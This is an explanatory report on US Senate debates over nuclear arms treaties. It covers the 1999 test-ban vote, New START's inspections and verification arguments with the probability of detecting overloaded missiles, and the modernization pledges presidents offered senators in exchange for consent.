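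Warner stressed that no earlier president had proposed a permanent ban on tests of any yield. He said, for example, that Eisenhower had insisted on keeping tests of less than 4.75 kilotons. But Eisenhower's 1960 proposal set the limit at seismic magnitude 4.75. By the formulas above, that would have allowed tests of up to about 2.5 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and about 11 kilotons in Nevada.

Richard Lugar of Indiana, an influential Republican supporter of arms control, rejected the treaty on both grounds. According to his colleague Slade Gorton's summary in the Congressional Record (1999) for October 13, Lugar thought the treaty was unverifiable, would prevent the United States from modernizing its weapons and making them safer, and would not stop countries such as North Korea from testing. He also regretted that the Senate was voting so soon.

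### Twelve days from agreement to vote

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on it for two years, and all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking him to act. At the end of September 1999, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, unexpectedly offered the Democrats a vote. They asked for more time, got another week and a longer debate, and on October 1 agreed to 14 hours, with one amendment for each party leader. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, said the alternative had been to block a treaty they had spent two years trying to bring to the floor.

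The Senate had spent less floor time on several other arms treaties, as Helms pointed out, including six hours on START II, a 1993 treaty with Russia. The haste did more harm in the committees. The Intelligence Committee, which had written a 350-page report on the INF Treaty, held one two-hour hearing on the test ban and wrote no report, so senators heard contradictory opinions from Shelby and Kerrey instead of a joint finding. The agreement that scheduled the vote also ruled out the conditions and understandings that senators normally use to win over doubtful colleagues. Levin recalled that the Senate had put off the Chemical Weapons Convention until after the 1996 election and used the time to add such conditions.

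Democrats soon realized they would lose. On October 11 Clinton asked the Senate in writing to postpone the vote. Warner, who opposed the treaty, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat who supported it, circulated a letter asking to delay the vote until the next Congress, in 2001. Daschle said more than half the Senate had signed.

But Helms insisted that Clinton promise in writing not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, and Clinton's letter did not include that promise. Daschle offered to leave the treaty alone for the rest of that Congress unless something extraordinary happened, but Republican leaders would not accept the exception. Some opponents also wanted a formal defeat. James Inhofe of Oklahoma argued that under international law, a country that has signed a treaty must not undermine it until it makes clear that it will not join. Daschle had said earlier in the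 debate that only the president could make that clear.

The Senate had one more chance to delay. It had set the treaty aside to work on a farm spending bill, and on October 13 Lott moved to return to the treaty. A simple majority could have refused. Robert Byrd, a former majority leader, asked for 15 minutes to speak first, but Lott objected. The motion passed 55 to 45, with every Democrat opposed. Warner voted for it despite his own letter, and Lugar and Specter voted for it although both had wanted to wait. The three probably did not want to defeat their own leader on a question of procedure.

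The Senate voted on the treaty that evening. Forty-four Democrats supported it, along with the Republicans John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Specter. Byrd answered "present". With 99 senators voting for or against, the treaty needed 66 votes and received 48.

A slower process would probably have narrowed that gap, because some senators said they would vote no only if forced to decide at once. But it would have had to win over 18 more senators, and Lugar's objections were not about timing. Doubts about monitoring probably turned fewer senators against the treaty than the fear of never testing again did. A better monitoring network would not have reassured the former defence secretaries about ageing warheads, but it might have won over senators who were prepared to trust the laboratories and worried mainly about Russia.

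### What later reviews found

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed both disputes in 2002 and again in 2012. On monitoring, the 2002 committee concluded that the completed network could reliably detect and identify ordinary underground tests down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It judged that even with decoupling and other tricks, no country could be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons.

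By 2012, the largest test a country could expect to hide had shrunk further. The second committee found that a country in those regions would have to keep a test below one kiloton, even in a perfect cavity, to hold its risk of detection to 10 percent. The hidden 1,000-ton test Kyl had described was therefore risky by then. His point about hydronuclear tests still held, since neither committee thought seismographs could enforce a limit of zero.

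Both committees also thought the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without nuclear tests, as long as it paid for the necessary science and staff. This largely supports the laboratory directors' conditional yes. Warner was right that the new methods were unproven in 1999, but they developed well enough for the laboratories to keep certifying the weapons.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected it, although the network was still unfinished. North Korea had announced the test in advance and made no attempt to muffle it, so the detection is better evidence that the network can detect small tests than that it can detect hidden ones.

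Seismologists have kept working on both old problems. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference paper, re-analysed Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk using magnitudes from a fixed set of stations. Its formula gave estimates that closely matched the yields Russia had disclosed in the early 1990s. In 2025 Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos studied whether an earthquake could mask an explosion. Their detector found a buried 1.7-ton blast 97 percent of the time in quiet conditions, but only 37 percent when an earthquake struck within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres. A nuclear explosion that small would still violate a zero-yield treaty, although it would be almost 600 times weaker than the one-kiloton test Kyl had worried about.

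## Why did New START pass with fewer inspections than the treaty before it?

The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, although the treaty allowed fewer American inspections in Russia than its predecessor, START I. START I had expired a year earlier, and American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base since. The new treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The argument over verification was mostly about the warheads, which satellites cannot see.

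The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee read the same secret estimate and drew different conclusions from it. Christopher Bond of Missouri, the Republican vice chairman, told the Senate on November 18, in *New START Treaty* (2010), that the United States could not "reliably verify" the warhead limit. Dianne Feinstein of California, the Democratic chairman, concluded on December 15, in a speech with the same title (2010), that U.S. intelligence agencies could monitor Russia effectively.

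### What changed from START I

The table compares the two treaties. Its figures come from supporters' speeches and from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010), which recommended that the Senate consent to ratification.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on deployed warheads | 6,000 | 1,550 |
| How missile warheads count | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number actually on each missile |
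| Inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Of these, inspections that check a missile's warheads | 10 | 10 |
| Sites to inspect | About 70, in four countries | 35, all in Russia |
| Votkinsk missile plant | Permanent American presence | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Telemetry from missile tests | Exchange of nearly all of it | Up to five exchanges a year, if both sides agree |
| Serial numbers for tracking | On road-mobile missiles | On all missiles and heavy bombers |

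American inspectors had watched the gates of the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk for more than 20 years, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I. Russia had made clear years earlier that it would oppose keeping them there, since it had no similar post at an American plant, and neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted that they stay. New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles, so the United States had less need to count them as they left the factory. Instead, the treaty required Russia to announce each missile's departure and serial number two days ahead, so the United States had time to aim a satellite at the plant.

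The serial numbers, which the treaty called unique identifiers, went into a shared database that listed where each missile and bomber was. The two countries had to update it fully every six months and report most changes within five days. If inspectors found a missile at a base where the database did not list it, they would have evidence of at least a mistake.

Telemetry had mattered under START I because it helped show how many warheads a type of missile could release, but no limit in New START depended on such data. The Pentagon also wanted to protect data from tests of missile defence interceptors, which a broad duty to exchange telemetry might have forced it to hand over.

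Supporters defended the drop from 28 inspections to 18 on two grounds. First, Russia had half as many sites to inspect as in the early 1990s, partly because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up their nuclear weapons. Second, ten of the 18 inspections, called Type One, combined two checks that START I had counted separately, one of a base's declared weapons and one of a single missile's warheads. John Kerry of Massachusetts, the chairman of Foreign Relations, called this "two for one" in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4833* (2010). Counting each Type One inspection as two brings the total to 28, the same as under START I.

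James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, instead used as his baseline the roughly 600 inspections the United States had carried out in the 15 years of START I, or 40 a year. His figure is probably higher than START I's yearly quota of 28 because it includes visits outside the quota, such as the first inspections to check Russia's declarations. In the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, said that New START allowed more inspections per site than START I. She was right if the baseline is 28 inspections a year, but not if it is 40. New START's 18 inspections at 35 sites come to 0.51 per site each year, while START I's 70 sites give 0.40 with 28 inspections and 0.57 with 40.

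### Why satellites could no longer check the warhead limit

New START kept the number of warhead inspections at ten a year, but the United States depended on them much more than it had under START I. Under START I, a missile that could carry ten warheads generally counted as ten, even if it held fewer. Analysts could therefore calculate the total by counting the missiles of each type, which satellites do well, and multiplying by the number assigned to that type. If Russia had 50 missiles of a type that counted as ten warheads and 100 of a type that counted as one, its total was 600, and analysts could work this out without inspecting any missiles. Inspections and telemetry guarded against missiles carrying more than their assigned number.

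Under New START, those same 150 missiles could carry from 150 to 600 warheads and would look the same from space whatever the number. Feinstein presented the change as an improvement because there would be "no more guessing" about whether a missile carried one warhead or eight. She was right about any missile that inspectors examined, but the United States had lost its independent way of calculating the total.

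The American military benefited from the change. It planned to load its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry and store the spares, so that it could add them if Russia cheated or one type of warhead failed. The Pentagon planned to deploy up to 240 missiles on submarines. A rule that treated each as fully loaded with eight warheads would have counted 1,920 warheads on those missiles alone, more than the treaty's entire limit of 1,550. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged that both countries had to weigh verification against military flexibility, secrecy and cost.

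Bond thought this a bad trade because Russia had obstructed American warhead inspections on certain types of missiles under START I, often with the covers it placed over the warheads to hide their design. He argued that the United States could still verify the START I limits because it relied mainly on satellites and the counting rule, but that it would have no comparable alternative if Russia obstructed inspections under New START.

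The negotiators had tried to prevent a repeat. Russia had to let American inspectors see and measure a hard cover before first using it. Inspectors could also use radiation detectors on any object Russia declared non-nuclear. These rules made an honest inspection easier, but the Americans still needed Russian cooperation.

### One estimate, two conclusions

According to Feinstein, the intelligence agencies finished drafting in June 2010 their National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring the treaty. Her committee received it on June 30, questioned senior intelligence officials in July and then sent them more than 70 written questions. The Washington Times (2010) reported a new estimate in December, but the Foreign Relations Committee had already cited one in its October report, so the December document may have been an update. Feinstein and Bond each wrote a classified paper for other senators,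 so the public heard only part of their arguments.

Bond said he had been inclined to support the treaty until he studied the intelligence. He pointed out that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of Russia's missiles. Because the treaty let any missile carry any number of warheads, a correct count on one missile revealed little about the others. Finding more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared would be suspicious, but Russia could offer an excuse, and one overloaded missile would not prove that Russia's whole force exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads.

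He also described how Russia could prepare a breakout without breaking any rule. It could deploy a missile with one warhead, flight-test the same type with six, and store the other five nearby. START I had prevented this by counting the warheads a missile could carry. New START also set no limit on spare missiles, so Russia could stockpile those too.

Feinstein answered the breakout argument by saying that Russia had little incentive to cheat. Russian forces were already near or below the new limits and had been shrinking for ten years. Russia would have to reverse that trend in secret and risk exposure, when it could simply withdraw from the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee added that Russia would have to build more missiles to gain much from stored warheads, whereas the United States already had missiles with room for more warheads.

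Feinstein did not dispute Bond's percentage. She said 18 visits were enough because there were fewer sites and each visit covered more. Her strongest point was that the Senate could not choose START I instead. Without New START there would be no inspections, no data exchange and no treaty promise to leave American satellites alone. She overstated this when she said rejecting the treaty would mean "no monitoring", since satellites would have kept watching Russia. But they would have had more to do, and she cited a report that the intelligence agencies would need to divert some satellites from Iraq and Afghanistan. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said more carefully that "we're better off with it."

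Bond accepted that the United States would generally be able to monitor Russian forces better with the treaty than without it, though he thought the gain might be modest in some important respects. The Foreign Relations Committee, which supported the treaty, conceded that it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many deployed warheads Russia had. The two sides were fairly close on the technical facts, but Bond wanted a treaty whose main limit the United States could confirm, while Feinstein asked whether the agencies would know enough about Russian forces overall.

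### The odds of finding an overloaded missile

Inspecting a small sample, even one as small as Bond's 2 to 3 percent, can be quite good at catching widespread cheating. Suppose that a share *f* of Russian missiles carry more warheads than Russia declares, and that inspectors choose missiles at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a missile with no extra warheads. The probability that all *n* choices do so is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

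If 5 percent of the missiles are overloaded, a year's quota of ten inspections has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The hundred inspections allowed over the treaty's ten-year term have a more than 99 percent chance of finding one.

| Share of missiles overloaded | 10 inspections (one year) | 30 inspections (three years) | 100 inspections (ten years) |
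|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5 percent | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 10 percent | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 percent | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, if inspectors choose at random.*

Richard Lugar of Indiana, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations, said on December 20 that Russia would probably have only about 350 deployed missiles seven years after the treaty took effect (Congressional Record, 2010). If Russia put five extra warheads on 5 percent of those missiles, or 17 or 18 of them, it would gain about 90 warheads, which is 6 percent of the limit. To hide 1,000 extra warheads at five per missile, it would have to overload 200 missiles, more than half the force, and inspectors would almost certainly find one within a single year.

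This calculation weakens Bond's first point, because the odds depend on how many missiles inspectors check and how many are overloaded, and very little on the percentage of the force they visit. It does not address the rest of his argument.

The formula gives the chance of finding an overloaded missile, but finding one may not prove a violation of the 1,550-warhead limit. The Foreign Relations Committee largely agreed with Bond on this. If inspectors found six warheads on a missile declared to have three, and Russia had never declared six on any missile of that type, the committee thought it would be reasonable to infer deceit. But if Russia had declared six on some missiles of that type and three on others, one wrong count might be a clerical error. Several wrong counts would suggest a pattern, though the committee warned that systematic cheating could still be hard to prove.

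Russia might also exceed the warhead limit without misreporting any missile that inspectors saw, in which case *f* would be zero. Five Republicans on the committee pointed out that the first data exchange would not give the number of warheads on each missile. Russia would reveal those numbers for a base only after the inspectors had chosen it.

Russia would then have to lie about its totals, because the database listed the number of deployed warheads for each type of missile. American analysts could compare those totals with the sum of the counts inspectors were given at each base. But by Inhofe's count, Russia had 18 bases open to Type One inspections, and visiting them all would take nearly two years. Russia could legally move warheads between missiles during that time, which would give it an explanation if the numbers did not match.

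Analysts also could not estimate the total accurately from the sample. Suppose half of Russia's 350 missiles carry three warheads and half carry six, for a total of 1,575, slightly over the limit of 1,550. Ten random counts would give an estimate that was probably within about 330 of the true total, which is too imprecise to show whether Russia was over the limit. A hundred counts would reduce the margin to about 105, which is still too wide, and Russia might change its loads over the ten years needed to collect them. Inspectors could do better if every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads, as the committee noted, but the treaty did not require that.

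The choice of missiles would not be perfectly random either. Some submarines and mobile missiles would be away from base during any inspection, and Russia could put its extra warheads on those. The committee replied that crews and equipment must eventually return for training and maintenance, and that inspectors would notice from the serial numbers if a missile was always away. The calculation also depends on Russia continuing to admit inspectors, and its suspension of the treaty in 2023 showed that it might not.

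The calculation doesn't apply to Bond's breakout example, because there would be no violation to find. Inspectors would open the missile, see the single warhead Russia had declared, and correctly report no violation. Only a different treaty could have removed this risk, however many inspections were added. It would have had to ban keeping spare warheads and room on missiles for them, which the United States also planned to do.

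### Would cheating have mattered?

The administration's main reply to Bond was that Russia could not gain much by cheating, even if it succeeded. The State Department's assessment, which Bond quoted, judged that Russian cheating would have "little if any effect" on American second-strike forces, the weapons that could retaliate after a nuclear attack. It said that even large-scale cheating would leave American submarines and bombers able to survive and respond. Having 2,000 warheads instead of 1,550 would not help Russia find submarines hidden at sea.

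Robert Gates, the defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion in a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee. He wrote that extra Russian warheads would only marginally affect the survival of American land-based missiles. If Russia tried to gain a political advantage by cheating, the United States could put more submarines and bombers on alert and load more warheads onto its own missiles. Gates said the nation's top military commanders agreed that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout".

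Bond asked in reply, if no amount of cheating mattered militarily, "what is the value of this treaty in the first place?" He also thought that a large Russian breakout would raise tensions and cause extreme instability, regardless of what happened to the submarines.

His question exposed a change in the old argument about significant violations. When Harold Brown defended SALT II in 1979, he said the United States would detect any cheating large enough to matter. In 2010 officials still claimed they would get timely warning, but they relied more on the claim that hardly any cheating would matter. That argument can make almost any treaty look verifiable enough, even one with very poor monitoring, but it also makes the treaty's limits look less necessary.

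Supporters answered that the treaty was valuable for the information it provided. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that without it his staff would have to guess at Russia's forces. Guessing too low might leave the United States less secure, and guessing too high would waste money on weapons it did not need. This reason for the treaty holds even if Russian cheating could never threaten the submarines.

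Bond thought a smaller agreement to exchange information could provide the same benefit without requiring American cuts. The Bush administration had already suggested something similar, a less formal arrangement that might include voluntary data exchanges and visits, but Russia wanted a binding treaty and the two governments failed to agree. Bond gave no reason to think Russia would accept the idea if the Senate rejected New START.

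### Inhofe's amendment and the closed session

Inhofe and four other Republicans, James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso and Roger Wicker, wrote the minority views in the Foreign Relations Committee's report. They wanted "absolute confidence" in American monitoring, a standard that no earlier treaty had met, and repeated Bond's points about the small sample and the lost counting rule. They also expected the treaty's lenient rule for counting bombers' weapons to let Russia legally deploy well over 2,000 actual warheads under a limit of 1,550, which inspectors could not have prevented.

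Their complaints about verification came fourth in the document, after missile defence, Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty's effect on American plans for long-range missiles with conventional warheads. The five also objected that only two of the 22 witnesses at the committee's hearings had opposed the treaty.

On the Senate floor in December, Inhofe proposed tripling the inspections, from ten to 30 a year for Type One and from eight to 24 for Type Two. He argued, much as Jerome Wiesner had in 1961, that a smaller arsenal needs closer checking, and quoted Harold Brown, who had told senators the same thing in 1991. James Baker, the former secretary of state, supported the treaty but had testified that the new system did not appear as rigorous as START I's.

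Inhofe had other worries that his amendment would not have fixed. Russia would get 24 hours' notice of an inspection instead of nine. Inspectors would see only the remains of destroyed weapons and no longer watch the destruction itself, so he feared that Russia might show them the same debris more than once. He also recalled flying across Siberia's wilderness and thinking how much a country could hide there. Kerry answered that American intelligence was very good at spotting construction in Siberia. Extra inspections of declared bases would not have helped find missiles hidden elsewhere.

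More inspections would have made cheating at the bases easier to detect. By the formula above, if 5 percent of missiles were overloaded, 30 warhead inspections a year would have raised the chance of finding one in the first year from 40 to 79 percent. But Kerry pointed out that the Russians would get the same right. Inhofe said he did not mind, because "they cheat and we don't". The United States had eight bases open to Type One inspections, so each could expect nearly four visits a year. The base would have to stop moving missiles and bombers for at least a day before each visit and until the visit ended.

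The larger problem was that the amendment changed the treaty's text. Inhofe accepted that the treaty would have to go back to the Russian parliament and thought the framers of the Constitution had expected such exchanges. Kerry warned that renegotiating might leave the United States with no inspections for a year or two, or longer. He preferred to rely on the resolution of consent, which required the president to certify every year that American monitoring was good enough.

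On the afternoon of December 20, senators met in closed session in the Old Senate Chamber, where they could discuss the secret assessments of the treaty's verification. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, which favoured the treaty, had predicted in *Classified Session to Discuss New START* that senators would learn why defence and intelligence officials considered the monitoring effective. George LeMieux, a Florida Republican, said afterwards that they had also heard a lot about Russia's advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4847* (2010).

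A few hours later the Senate rejected Inhofe's amendment by 64 votes to 33. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 285* shows that eight Republicans voted against it and no Democrat voted for it. The day before, Risch had won 32 votes for an amendment linking the treaty to short-range weapons, which would not have improved American monitoring. So even just after a secret briefing on verification, an amendment on that subject won about as many votes as one based on another Republican objection.

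### The vote

Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, the Republican leader, quoted Bond's conclusion about the 1,550 limit and said he agreed. Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, a Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had called verification "probably the major issue" for him and planned to spend a weekend rereading the estimate. He said he wanted to support the treaty, but on December 21 he voted against ending the debate. The Senate voted 67 to 28 to end it.

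Thirteen Republicans joined the Democrats the next day to approve the treaty, according to *Senate ratifies START, passes 9/11 responders bill* on the Iowa political site Bleeding Heartland. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who voted no, said the treaty's verification was weaker than that of START I, which he had supported in 1992. He also objected that the treaty required the United States to give up more than Russia and ignored short-range weapons. Bond and McConnell had also voted for START I, so none of the three opposed every arms treaty with Moscow.

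At least four of the 33 senators who had wanted Inhofe's extra inspections voted for New START without them, since only 26 senators voted against the treaty and three did not vote. Obama's promises to modernize American nuclear weapons and the support of military leaders probably helped win over some Republicans. The expiry of START I also made the new treaty's weaknesses easier to accept, because a senator who wanted American inspectors back in Russia had no other treaty to vote for. Rejecting the test ban in 1999, by contrast, had left the existing monitoring in place.

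## What did presidents promise in return for consent?

Obama's promise to modernize American nuclear weapons, which helped New START through the Senate, followed a practice almost fifty years old. Presidents offer doubtful senators programmes the United States can carry out alone, such as new weapons, better satellites, or readiness to resume whatever the treaty bans. Officials often call these promises safeguards. A senator who suspects that the other side will cheat, and that American intelligence might miss it, can still vote yes if the programmes would leave the country strong enough to cope.

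The two-thirds rule gives such senators a lot of bargaining power. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for Congress, observes that debating a treaty's merits often changes no votes, but bargaining often does. If a president has 66 votes, the 67th senator can demand any concessions that wouldn't make the treaty's supporters prefer to have no treaty.

### The first safeguards

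The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs worried less about inspection than about the treaty causing "euphoria" and making the United States less vigilant. According to the *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, they thought a ban on all tests would need on-site verification, but one that allowed underground tests would not.

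So they supported the treaty on four conditions. The United States had to test aggressively underground, keep modern weapons laboratories that could attract good scientists, and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The fourth condition, and the only one that concerned monitoring, was that it improve its ability to detect violations.

The Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, asked President Kennedy to put his policy in writing. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". They covered the chiefs' four points, as well as Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany and the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war. Medalia credits the letter with winning over Dirksen, a Republican, and with him the Senate, which consented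 by 80 votes to 19. A speech from the debate, which the CIA filed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, cited the assurances in answer to the fear that Americans would trust the treaty's words and forget that Moscow might break it.

The underground tests went ahead, and in 1971 a Pentagon official credited them with much of what the military knew about protecting its newest missiles. But in 1976 President Ford weakened the promise about atmospheric tests, from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress barred any spending on that capability. By then the laboratories had learned so much from underground tests that few people missed it.

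### New weapons for SALT I and SALT II

In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs made a late demand for new weapons in return for supporting SALT I. President Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz point out in *The Ratification Premium* that this was a small concession, because his administration was already "determined to do" these things, in Henry Kissinger's words. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, wanted any later treaty on offensive weapons to set equal limits for both sides. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment, and after the Senate consented, the administration purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please the hawks. Neither the amendment nor the purge would have helped the United States catch Soviet cheating.

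The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) argued that promises like Laird's are weak because a later Congress or president can drop them. Laird had named three programmes to senators: Trident, the B-1, and a system called Site Defense. By 1977 only Trident survived, and President Carter himself had cancelled the B-1. The Heritage Foundation opposed SALT II, but its count gave senators good reason to be wary of the similar promises Carter's officials were now making. In April 1979 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that SALT II would let the United States deploy cruise missiles, Trident and the MX (a large new land-based missile) on schedule.

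Carter had asked for 3 percent growth in the defence budget after inflation, less than the 4 to 5 percent that Sam Nunn wanted in return for his vote. Carter publicly resisted the larger increase in July. He had reason to, since inflation was already high and three liberal senators had warned him not to offset the treaty with new weapons. On December 12 he announced an increase of about 4 percent. Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to complain of an "ongoing slippage" in America's military position.

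Kreps and colleagues think Carter nearly succeeded, and they quote a historian who judged that the treaty would have passed in August. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the bargaining before Nunn had to vote, so nobody knows whether 4 percent would have been enough. Carter said later that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises from him.

During the INF debate of 1988, the Senate Intelligence Committee obtained a promise of more money for intelligence. This promise was much more closely tied to concerns about cheating. Because the intelligence budget was secret, outsiders could not see how much was promised or whether the money arrived.

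In 1990 the Senate attached an updated set of safeguards to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, including "effective and continuing" underground tests, and consented by 98 votes to 0. Two years later the Senate joined the House in imposing a moratorium on all American nuclear tests, which halted the testing that the safeguards called for.

### Six safeguards that failed in 1999

President Clinton announced six safeguards in August 1995, a year before he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* prints them in full.

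| Safeguard | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| A | Run the Stockpile Stewardship Program, to keep confidence in its weapons high without tests |
| B | Keep modern nuclear laboratories that attract and retain scientists |
| C | Keep a basic ability to resume testing if it left the treaty |
| D | Continue research to improve its monitoring of the treaty |
| E | Develop its intelligence on nuclear programmes worldwide |
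| F | Be prepared to withdraw and test if it could no longer certify a key weapon |

Safeguards D and E addressed concerns about cheating, and the other four concerns about American weapons. Under Safeguard F, the secretaries of defence and energy would take advice from the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, among others. If both secretaries told the president that they no longer had high confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to the American deterrent, then in consultation with Congress he "would be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and test.

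In October 1999 the Democrats offered a firmer version as an amendment to the resolution. The secretaries would have to certify the weapons by December 31 each year. If they could not, they would advise the president on whether to test, and if he decided tests were necessary, he would have to leave the treaty. Joseph Biden explained that conditions in the resolution could bind later presidents, unlike Clinton's promises.

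The safeguards package helped secure support for the treaty inside the government. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said they supported the treaty "with the safeguards package", and the laboratory directors also made their support depend on it. But the package didn't win over the treaty's opponents. Jesse Helms said, "We do not have any problems with the safeguards." The Senate adopted them without objection on October 12 and rejected the treaty the next day.

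The opponents had little reason to trade their votes for stockpile stewardship, which was already under way and continued after the treaty failed. Medalia counts $68.9 billion in appropriations for it from 1996 to 2008, and Congress gave slightly more on average than presidents requested. Safeguard F also relied on the judgment of future presidents, which did little to reassure a senator who thought that the United States needed to test and that no president would dare to order it.

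### Jon Kyl and the $85 billion

Jon Kyl, who had led much of the opposition in 1999, asked for nuclear modernization before New START existed. In June 2008 he and two other Republican senators sent President George W. Bush recommendations "to halt the decline that is occurring in the nuclear deterrent". The laboratories and factories were old. Medalia describes a steam plant at one factory that had run continuously since 1954, and power lines at another that were 30 to 50 years old.

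New START gave Kyl a way to press the point. Other Republicans treated him as their negotiator. "When he talks, we listen," said Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican. Administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010.

The main promise was a larger budget for Weapons Activities, which pays for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. That budget was $6.384 billion in fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years, which he said was more than he would have preferred. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. That is an average of $8.5 billion a year, a third more than in 2010.

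Kyl withdrew his support the same month. The administration left the money on the table and found another Republican sponsor, Bob Corker of Tennessee.

### The conditions in the resolution

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a resolution with 10 conditions, and the final version had 14. The full text is in the Congressional Record. These are the conditions most relevant to monitoring and the nuclear budget.

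| Condition | What it required of the president |
|---|---|
| 2 | Certify, before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards, that American monitoring was sufficient |
| 4 | Tell two Senate committees at once if he determined that Russia intended to break out of the limits |
| 9 | Report within 60 days if Congress provided less money than the ten-year plan required |
| 10 | Report each January on whether Russia was complying |
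| 11 | Certify that he intended to modernize or replace the bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines |
| 13 | Certify that he intended to speed up the design of two buildings for plutonium and uranium work, and to request full funding for them |

Each year the president had to certify that national technical means, together with the treaty's own inspections and data exchanges, were "sufficient to ensure effective monitoring" of Russian compliance and to give timely warning of a breakout. From the second year he also had to explain how satellites and analysts would monitor compliance, and to update a long-term plan for that monitoring. He could keep these reports secret.

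This condition required each administration to assess every year whether its monitoring of Russia was sufficient and to formally record its answer. But the condition did not define "sufficient", and the officials who certified the monitoring worked for the president who wanted the treaty. It also did not specify what would happen if the president could not certify the monitoring, although the Senate added that an inability to monitor Russia would threaten national security.

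The Senate was more explicit about money. If Congress appropriated less than the ten-year plan called for, the president had to explain "whether and why" it was still in the national interest to remain in the treaty. A budget cut could therefore reopen the question of whether to stay in the treaty, even if Russia was complying perfectly. The condition could not force Congress to appropriate the money, but it recorded the Senate's view that the United States was committed to the plan.

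Only four of the 14 conditions were mainly about Russian compliance or American monitoring of it. Several others covered missile defence, short-range nuclear weapons and long-range conventional missiles. That July, Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official who thought the treaty weak but its numbers tolerable, had suggested provisions on all three subjects (Ford (2010), in *Selling “New START”*). A sceptic like Ford could get much of what he wanted without any change to the inspections.

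### Did the pledges change votes?

Alexander is the clearest example of a senator who tied his vote to a presidential promise. He told the Senate on December 21, 2010, that he would vote for New START because it left the United States with plenty of warheads and because Obama had committed to the $85 billion plan. Alexander had followed Kyl's lead on what to ask for but not on the treaty itself, which Kyl voted against the next day. Corker also voted yes, and Kreps and colleagues think the package helped secure his endorsement.

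Such promises did not always win votes. Officials assured Mike Enzi of Wyoming that they had planned and funded modernization, which he supported, but he still voted no. He wanted a firm promise to keep all 450 missile silos, some of which were in his state. He also made a demand that no budget could have met: "We should not settle for some verification—we must require full verification."

The timing of the vote is a rival explanation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) argues that Obama gave a few moderate Republicans political cover by holding the vote after the November elections and before the new Congress met. Three of the 13 Republicans who voted yes, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, were about to leave the Senate. But if all three had voted no, the treaty would still have had 68 votes, and it needed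 only 65. The timing and the money probably worked together, since senators who were free to vote yes still needed a reason they could give to other Republicans.

Kreps and colleagues explain with a mathematical model why a bought endorsement can persuade anyone. They score a politician's satisfaction with military spending as

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is the share of national resources that the country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over.

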